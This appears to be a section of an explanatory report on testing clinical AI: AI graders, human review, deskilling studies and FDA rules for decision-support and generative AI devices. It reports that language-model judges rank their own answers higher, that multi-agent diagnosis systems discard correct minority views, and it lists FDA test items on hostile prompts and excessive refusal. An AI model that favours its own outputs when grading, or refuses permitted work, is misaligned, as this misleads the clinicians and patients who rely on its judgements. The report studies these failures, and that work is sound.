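The AI judge's kappa was 0.96 against the strict clinician but fell below 0.70, the minimum Basu had set for validation, against the other. The clinicians' kappa with each other was only 0.56. Basu relies on the strict comparison because the study plan specified that standard in advance. That is a fair reason, but the high agreement shows only that the judge applies a strict standard, not that the standard is right. One disputed answer gave just one of five required cancer screening recommendations.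 A doctor who knows the other four might find it useful, but a patient who books only that test could miss a cancer.

A vendor could double its model's score on these 100 answers by changing the grader, so an accuracy figure means little without the marking standard. The size of the gap may not generalise, because Basu deliberately included extra borderline answers, which probably widened it. The study is also a single-author preprint with at least one error. It reports 14 disagreements between the clinicians, but if one passed 26 answers and the other passed 13, the number of disagreements must be odd.

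### Language models as graders

An AI judge like Basu's receives a question, one or more answers and usually a rubric, and returns a score or a ranking. Researchers use these judges because doctors can't read thousands of answers for every new model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used them. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three. Researchers reported no test for bias in 36 of the 49.

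When experts take part, they may write reference answers, score the same outputs as the AI judge, or review a sample of its verdicts afterwards. Li and colleagues consider reference answers the strongest of these checks because they don't depend on the judge. AI judges' reported agreement with experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, where doctors' agreement with one another is about as low. An AI judge is therefore hardest to validate on questions that have no reference standard.

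AI judges also have known biases. Some change their preference when the order of two answers changes, and many favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, cites an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even after the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions.

Ansari and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted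 without a rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it only slightly.

Buckley and colleagues tested three leading models as judges on four clinical tasks and found that they did not systematically favour their own answers. These judges scored answers against published rubrics, whereas those in the other study ranked competing answers side by side, which may account for the difference. But the three judges differed in how often they agreed with physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians agreed with each other on 67% of scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with them on 30% or less.

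To bring a judge's scores closer to those of physicians, Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, PrecepTron, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. It matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of five tasks. This is a practical way to score thousands of new answers as a panel would, but the model learns that panel's preferences, including any mistakes. A rubric that accepts any of ten diagnoses may also reward good guesses. When GPT-5 saw only about the first 40 words of a difficult case, its list of ten possible diagnoses earned credit 42% of the time, but its top diagnosis was right only 12% of the time.

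Another problem arises when graders must choose one answer even when they consider several reasonable. If a doctor would accept an appointment today or tomorrow but the form allows only one choice, a judge that picks the other looks wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In their experiment, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The experiment involved rating toxic comments, so the figure may not apply to medicine, but the method suits questions of urgency. Testers could count an answer as an error only if it falls outside the range that competent doctors accept.

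### Agreement among models

A hospital can reduce the effect of one judge's biases by using several judges, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models used as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. They asked ten judges which of two answers was better, using general rather than medical questions with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By the same correction that reduces repeated scans of one patient to fewer independent cases, ten judges provide as much information as

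10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. Choosing better judges from different companies didn't fix this. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority was still right 93% of the time, so the panel was useful. A unanimous verdict just deserves much less confidence than three separate opinions would.

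Some medical systems build this kind of agreement into the diagnosis by having several language models take the roles of different specialists, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) audited six such designs on 14,400 cases. In 98.42% of cases, models repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.76%, the final answer relied on a model's assigned role instead of evidence, as when the "cardiologist" model's answer prevailed because of its title. In 5.11%, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

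The last figure is the most worrying because the system had the right answer and discarded it, whereas repetition does no harm when the initial view is correct. The audit relied on an AI judge, which Zhu and colleagues checked against the majority vote of three medical experts. The experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 failures it had flagged, so the highest rates are probably overstated. If only three quarters of the flags for repetition were right, though, repetition would still affect about three quarters of cases. When five simulated specialists agree, a doctor should treat this as one opinion unless the system's designers can show that the models checked the evidence separately.

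### Which judgements a test can settle

If a man has suspected prostate cancer, testers can score a system's diagnosis against a biopsy as the reference standard, though they should report how often pathologists disagree about the samples. They can't score its judgement of how soon he should see a specialist in the same way, but they can check whether the answer falls within the range that competent doctors would accept. If it does, they can claim that it matches current practice. If researchers later randomise patients to shorter and longer waits, they can also measure how much harm the longer wait does.

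Whether he should have an operation, by contrast, depends partly on how bad he considers each outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years surgery prevents three deaths per 100 men and leaves 20 of them incontinent. Surgery is the better choice if he considers death ten times as bad as incontinence, but not if he considers it five times as bad. Larger trials would give more precise rates of death and incontinence, but neither they nor a vote of urologists would establish which ratio he should use.

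Any system that recommends surgery or advises against it implies such a ratio, even if its developers never chose one. The cut-off on a scan model also implies one, because it trades missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies. The $100,000 that the hospital in an earlier example assigned to a missed cancer did the same. A manufacturer can often settle the equivalent question itself, for example by deciding how long a harmless scratch on a vial may be, and then score the inspection model against that rule. A hospital can test a system's estimates of deaths and side effects and delegate them if they are good enough, but the patient should choose the ratio because he has to live with the result.

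## Does review by a person supply the missing check?

A system that passes its tests will still make some errors, and the usual safeguard is to have a person check its outputs. How much this helps depends on how often the person notices the errors.

The reviewer needs information of her own, such as the original scan or the patient's history. If she sees only the software's conclusion, she can do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible. She also needs enough time to reach her own judgement and enough skill for that judgement to be useful. Finally, she needs the authority to overrule the system. An inspector who spots a cracked vial can't do much about it if only the shift manager may stop the belt. (The FDA asks a related question, whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, which the next section covers.)

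### How much a second look removes

Suppose a scan model gives the wrong answer on 5% of scans, and the radiologist who reviews its answers misses 20% of those errors. The share of scans on which an error gets through is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1%. This calculation is correct only if the 20% is her miss rate on the scans that the model gets wrong. Her miss rate on scans in general is probably lower, because a faint tumour is hard for both of them. If their errors are correlated in this way and she misses 60% of the model's errors, 3% get through. If she also accepts half of the outputs without looking, she misses 80% of the errors and 4% get through.

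Reviewers also overturn correct outputs. The table assumes she does this to 2% of the correct outputs she examines.

| Reviewer | Model's errors that get through | Correct outputs overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Misses 20% of the model's errors | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Misses 60%, because the same scans are hard for both | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Misses 60% and accepts half of the outputs unexamined | 4.0% | 0.95% | 4.95% |

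The figures are invented, and the totals treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. But they show that a hospital can pay a radiologist to review every scan and still have almost the same error rate.

### Radiologists with and without AI advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how radiologists use advice from software. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions in random order: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

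The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, even though they shifted their estimates towards the system's. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the system's confidence was high and less accurate when it was low. The radiologists did become more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the system didn't have.

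Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, which is the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-rays. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray moves her to 3 to 1. The system also predicts odds of 3 to 1 because of the same shadow. If she treats the two as independent evidence, she will arrive at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But the system has added no new information, so the probability should still be 75%. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the predictions too little weight would still leave radiologists better off with them than without them, whereas this double counting can leave them worse off.

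The X-rays came from past patients, so no one's treatment depended on the answers, and the algorithm dates from 2019. Newer software would probably outperform more of the radiologists, but that wouldn't stop them from counting the same shadow twice, once in their own reading and again in the software's.

In routine hospital work, radiologists seem to disagree with the software less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, so the radiologist can know the result before reading the scan. Radiologists rejected 30% of these positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

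The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Neither agreement rates nor records of how closely they looked at the alerts can distinguish the two. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive findings, but those who did so for 8% or 45% of the alerts agreed with 81%. A radiologist who mostly ignores the alerts can therefore have the same agreement rate as one who examines many of them. Patient mortality was roughly unchanged after the software arrived, but it depends on many things besides how one scan is read.

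A hospital could add stored scans with deliberately wrong flags to the queue and count how many of those flags radiologists reject, to test whether they are deferring to the system or learning which flags to trust. If they rejected fewer of the wrong flags each year, that would be evidence of automation bias. If they kept rejecting the wrong flags while accepting more of the right ones, they would be learning.

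### When checking isn't worth the reviewer's effort

A reviewer without any bias may still have reasons to stop checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and put some effort into checking the result. If the system is right with probability *p*ₐ, the worker is right with probability *p*ᵥᵥ when she does the task herself, and she detects a share φ of the system's errors, then delegating with checks succeeds with probability

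*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ × *p*ᵥᵥ

The last factor is included because the worker has to redo the task after detecting an error and may get it wrong again. More effort raises φ, but each additional error is harder to find. The worker chooses the level of effort that is best for her, and a correct answer is usually worth less to her than to her employer.

Better software can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time and is so poor at spotting the software's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Being right instead of wrong is worth 14 points to her, and the effort of reading a scan herself is equivalent to losing 2 points. If the software is right 60% of the time, copying its answers would lose her 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 points, so she reads the scans. If the vendor then improves the software to 65%, copying loses her only 1.4 points, so she starts copying and accuracy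 falls from 75% to 65%. Huang and colleagues find that small changes can cause abrupt switches like this one. They suggest rewarding the checking itself where an employer can observe it.

Huang and colleagues show how a hospital could estimate the quantities in their model, using 38 cases read by one clinician in the X-ray experiment. They count a case as correct only if all 14 findings match the experts' labels. The clinician was right in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with the AI system, which was right in 14 (36.8%) by itself. From these figures they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the system's errors. The estimate depends on a single case, the difference between 15 and 14, and they don't present it as a validation of the model. The model also ignores correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns.

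### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer who does less of the work herself may become worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-marking software and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 highly experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

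The study was observational, and the software wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists or different patients could have lowered the detection rate. Even with the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. If a loss of unaided skill were the only change, the software should have made up for at least some of it. The figure is therefore compatible with a loss of skill, but also with a change in patients or workload. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

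Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists had come to rely too much on the software. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using such software, and another in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. If the loss of skill is real, doctors in the group without the software in the colonoscopy trials described earlier may also have been performing below their usual standard, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

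Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill in his review. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this shift is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

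A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

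| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so that group's result is less certain.

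Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, so any loss of skill may disappear once they stop using it altogether. That wouldn't help a hospital whose software fails for a day during routine use, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without the software did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, notes that endoscopists found more large and high-grade adenomas without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. The study was observational, so unrecorded differences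 between patients may explain these results. If the software does distract endoscopists, a hospital that tracks only the overall detection rate could miss it.

### When people and software do better together

Some combinations of person and software do outperform either alone, as in a 2022 breast-screening study by Leibig and co-authors that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity by 12% in relative terms. But a gain over unaided readers doesn't show that the readers contributed anything, because the software alone might have done even better. GPT-4 alone did better on the written cases described earlier than doctors did with its help.

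The division of work probably explains part of the difference between the successes and the X-ray experiment. In the mammography studies described earlier, MASAI's radiologists were instructed to keep the software's marks off until the end of a reading, and PRAIM's alert appeared only after a radiologist had called an examination normal. The radiologists could see the software's overall rating, but they could search the images themselves before it pointed to anything. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists received a probability and had to decide how to combine it with their own opinion.

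The reader's starting skill matters too. In Norway, only the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the software. These studies differ in many other ways, and none isolated the effect of reading order, so reading order is a plausible but unproven explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays are best read by either the radiologist alone or the AI system alone, and that few are best read by a radiologist who has seen the system's prediction. They expect far more cases to suit this combined approach if radiologists learn to combine the evidence correctly.

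### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In selective deferral, the software settles the cases in which its confidence score is above a set threshold and sends the rest to a person. The score a model reports for itself may be of little use. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small language model gave its diagnoses a confidence score of 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so a hospital couldn't have used those scores to pick out the most reliable half.

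Their method instead hides the model's diagnosis and reasoning and has the same model rate whether the collected evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. The hospital then sets the threshold as follows:

1. Run the model on local cases with known diagnoses and set the threshold so that the top-scoring half would be accepted.
2. Calculate the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct, and the lower 95% confidence bound on that share.
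3. If the bound is at least 95%, let the software settle cases above the threshold.
4. If it isn't, run each consultation five times and test whether cases with a consistent diagnosis meet the target. If they don't, send every case to a clinician.

On 551 benchmark cases of common acute conditions, the model was right in 84% of all cases and in 98.9% of the half that the protocol accepted. The protocol deferred 85 of the model's 88 errors to clinicians and accepted the other three. About three in ten of the deferred cases contained an error, which gives a reviewer more reason to stay alert than a long run of correct answers would. On cases of acute abdominal pain, the protocol needed the five runs. On cases from many specialties, where the model was right less than half the time, the protocol deferred everything.

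These are good results, but the study is a preprint, one of its lead authors works for a medical device company, and the acute cases were simulated consultations. Even at the same accuracy, a hospital that saw 100,000 cases a year and accepted the diagnosis in half of them would accept about 550 wrong diagnoses, or nearly 1,600 at the upper end of the confidence interval.

No clinician would see these errors beforehand, because a wrong diagnosis with a high score never reaches one. Running the model again helps when its answers vary between similar diseases, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. Qiu and colleagues found this problem in liver cancer records that lacked key imaging findings or came from patients with unusual tumours. Similarly, a model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain might confidently clear a patient whose lung has collapsed but who hasn't had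 a drain inserted yet. The hospital can raise the threshold to catch confident errors, but this also sends many more correct diagnoses to clinicians.

### What review costs

As a system improves, each error that a reviewer catches takes more of her time. The time per caught error is

minutes per review ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

If each review takes three minutes, 5% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, it takes an average of 75 minutes of review to catch one error. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and the reviewer catches 40%, it takes 25 hours. At those lower rates, reviewing a million decisions a year would take 50,000 hours and catch 2,000 of the 5,000 errors.

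*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) includes this cost in a calculation based on 324 chest X-rays and 159 radiologists from the same X-ray experiment. A policy assigns each X-ray to the AI system, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist who sees the system's prediction. When the radiologists' time was free, choosing case by case raised the diagnostic score by only about 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the best single option for every X-ray. As their time became more expensive, the best policy shifted to the AI system alone. The score penalizes a missed disease and a false alarm of the same size equally, so it may undervalue a radiologist who catches the more dangerous errors.

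Whether 25 hours of review per caught error is too much depends on the harm the error would have done. If a radiologist costs $200 an hour, each catch costs $5,000. That is well worth paying to find a cancer if the hospital values a missed one at $100,000, as in the earlier example, and the radiologist does little harm by overturning correct outputs. Spending $5,000 to save a $20 vial from being wrongly discarded would make no sense.

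Where reviewing every decision would take more time than it's worth, reviewers can examine a random sample of finished decisions. A sample of 5,000 at 15 minutes each takes 1,250 hours, a fortieth of the time a full review would take. Reviewers can read each scan carefully without seeing the software's answer, so they can't defer to it. If they find 25 errors, the hospital can estimate the error rate at 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.7%, assuming the reviewers' judgements are right. If many of the errors come from one scanner, the hospital can stop using the model on that scanner and recheck its earlier scans. A model that doesn't change will keep making the same mistake, so finding one cause can prevent many later errors.

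Sampling doesn't help a patient whose wrong result wasn't in the sample. It suits decisions where errors are rare and someone can still correct them afterwards, or where reviewers checking every case would catch few of them. A vial manufacturer can often meet these conditions by holding each batch until inspectors have examined a sample. A hospital shouldn't rely on sampling alone when a wrong output would lead straight to surgery.

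A hospital that uses selective deferral should draw its sample from the cases the software settled alone, because clinicians already see the others. At the error rate Qiu and colleagues found among accepted cases, a random sample of 300 would contain about three wrong diagnoses. That is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but each would be a case where the software was wrong yet confident enough to pass the threshold.

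## What do medical regulators ask for before software may diagnose?

US law relies on human review to decide which software to regulate, even though such review catches fewer errors than hospitals might hope. If a clinician can independently review the basis of a program's advice, the program may not count as a medical device, in which case its developer can sell it without going through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, gives the FDA's interpretation of it.

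### Advice that a clinician can check

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the current version, which the FDA issued on January 29 to replace one from January 6. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption:

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and practice guidelines.
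3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The scan model fails the first condition, so it is a device even if radiologists check its output carefully. The line between medical information and a pattern can be fine. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition.

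For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the general method (machine learning, for example), the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that a doctor can judge whether these fit her patients. The software should also tell her when a patient's inputs are missing or unexpected. The condition doesn't require anyone to follow the model's calculations. The FDA adds that it helps if the doctor can see how the logic applied to a particular patient, though this is hard to show with a neural network.

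An opaque system that works from written records could therefore have a case for exemption. The doctor would check the system from the outside herself, using test results that no regulator had examined before the sale. The exemption also depends on whether the developer intends the doctor to be able to review the basis for the system's output. Doctors may not actually review it, and the FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing.

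The agency reasons that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software, is stronger when people are in a hurry. It therefore doesn't accept that a doctor can independently review software's advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. A sepsis warning would fail the requirement for independent review because hours matter in treating sepsis.

### How far the 2026 guidance loosened the rule

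Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's January updates changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the approach to time-critical decisions is unchanged, because the FDA only moved that restriction from the third condition to the fourth. It also notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

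The FDA has mainly relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer. It still holds that a specific diagnosis or directive fails the third condition. But it now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees the software as a device |
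|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

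So the FDA has relaxed the rule for decisions that can wait, but not for scans or emergencies. The relaxation is also easier to reverse than the exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it without Congress.

It also has a practical weakness, because the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees one diagnosis can't tell how close the second most likely one was, as with the ambiguous bone marrow cell. With a list of options, she would at least have known that there was more than one diagnosis to consider.

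### Comparison with an earlier device, or a new type

Software that counts as a device usually needs the FDA's permission before sale, and the evidence depends on the route.

| Route | When a manufacturer can use it | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective as the earlier one |
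| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | Regulatory controls can give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives that assurance for this device |

In a 510(k), the new device may use different technology from the earlier device, called the predicate, if the difference doesn't raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer might submit evidence from a laboratory test or from running the software on stored scans, and it generally doesn't need a trial showing that patients do better.

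Under De Novo, the first company with a new type of device has a harder task than those that follow. The FDA writes special controls for that type of device, such as particular performance tests, and later manufacturers must meet them. Those manufacturers can then use the first device as a predicate. The FDA used this route in 2018 for the autonomous eye-screening system covered in the next section.

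A comparison can be no more informative than the evidence for the predicate. If nobody showed that the first device helped patients, a long line of equivalent devices can follow without anyone showing that they help either. Small losses can also add up from one device to the next if each comparison is too small to detect them, as can happen in a series of non-inferiority trials.

### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

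Reports conflict on whether any authorised device uses generative AI, which produces text or images. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, as proof that a narrow function built on a language model can get 510(k) clearance.

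The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry lists UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator. The agency cleared it on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* identifies the predicate, the existing device to which UpDoc was compared, as d-Nav, an earlier insulin system. A health professional sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The app collects the patient's readings, which the patient can give by voice or text, and computes the next instruction from that plan.

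The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not generative AI or a language model. Innolitics itself describes the product as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, which always produces the same dose from the same inputs. If a language model runs the conversation, either report could be defended, depending on whether that makes UpDoc a generative AI device. Either way, the clearance does not set a precedent for letting an opaque model choose a dose.

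The evidence was correspondingly limited. The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under both clinical studies and non-clinical performance. It relied on studies showing that patients and professionals could use the app safely, and on documents about software testing, hazards and security. The summary gives no error rate for the conversation. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records a glucose reading of 150, the app could follow the doctor's rule correctly and still give the wrong dose.

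The summary does contain some exact requirements, in the company's pre-approved plan for software changes (a later section covers these plans). Updated versions must pass 100% of their automated tests and make no unit conversion errors. Developers can reasonably promise this for fixed arithmetic, but not for a diagnosis.

### A grid of activity and consequence

The FDA has been considering that harder case since November 2024, when its advisers met to discuss generative AI devices. On August 18, 2026, it sought public comment through *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the ideas in it. According to Mondaq, the paper starts from the premise that these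 devices accept open-ended inputs and can answer similar questions differently, so nobody can test every possible input.

The FDA would place each function on a grid. One axis is activity, which has four levels ranging from giving information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to giving information that pushes the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

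Innolitics reports examples that show why the FDA wants both axes. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high-risk even though the software takes no action itself. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is lower-risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. The AMA's billing scale would put both actions at the same level because it classifies only what the software does.

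The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a developer couldn't lower the risk by adding "talk to your doctor". It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would count both sending everyone to the emergency department and sending too few people as harms. The same output may carry more risk when the user is a patient rather than a doctor, or a generalist rather than a specialist, because that user is less able to notice a mistake.

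A developer still couldn't use the grid to plan a study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the existing device classes, or which functions are devices.

### Examining software like a clinician

The FDA is considering an approach to software similar to the way medical schools assess students. Examiners can't test a student on every patient she will ever meet, so they sample her abilities and then watch her work. Software developers would begin with benchmarking, running large numbers of test cases without patients. They would choose from ten elements according to the device's purpose and risk.

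| Area | Element | What testers might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case gets worse, and whether it reassures or alarms people too readily |
| Safety | Limits of its role | Whether hostile prompts or long conversations draw it off its task, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Uncertainty | False confidence when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
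| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, or a diagnosis reached too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording that patients understand and that doesn't pressure them or invite over-reliance |
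| Generalisability | Consistency | The same answer when testers repeat, reword or reorder the question |
| Generalisability | Groups of patients | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic devices | Acting in steps | Safe plans, detection of faulty tools, and a human check before anything irreversible |

The last element applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Developers would test the finished product rather than the general-purpose model inside it, because instructions, filters and the user interface all affect the results.

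The list covers failures that a single accuracy score would hide, such as the harmful advice in the Kenyan clinics that a test against guidelines would have missed. Each of the ten elements needs a sensible pass mark. Suppose that, for each element, a developer had to test 299 cases without an error, enough to support an error rate below 1%. A good device with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass one such test 22% of the time, and all ten about once in three million attempts. Regulators would have to allow some errors and require larger tests.

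The FDA suggests that developers set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance and use graders who are independent of both the device's sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could be the grader if it met the same standard. Its independence would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would not remove the mistakes that models from different companies share.

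Public benchmarks also have problems. A model may have seen the questions during training, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble the device's patients. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold test data that developers never see, which would keep the questions out of training. Developers who used the same test set repeatedly would still learn a little about it from each reported score.

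### Five ways to confirm performance in the clinic

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, so it would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

1. Running the device on stored data from real patients, with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment, the FDA's name for the silent running described earlier.
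3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Clinicians' judgements of the device's output in real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Written cases provide a complete patient history, so they don't test whether the software asks for missing information. Testers can check this with actors playing patients, who can answer vaguely, forget to mention a drug or leave the important symptom until last.

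Only the prospective study can show what happened to patients who received care with the device, and the FDA says not every device would need one. That is reasonable for advice about poison ivy, but with advice about chest pain, a hospital that knew only that clinicians agreed with the software would not know whether any patients had stayed home with a heart attack.

When no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with a median clinician. The result could depend on who the device is compared with. For example, a device that gives acceptable advice on chest pain in 88% of cases would do better than a median family doctor at 85% but worse than a median cardiologist at 94%.

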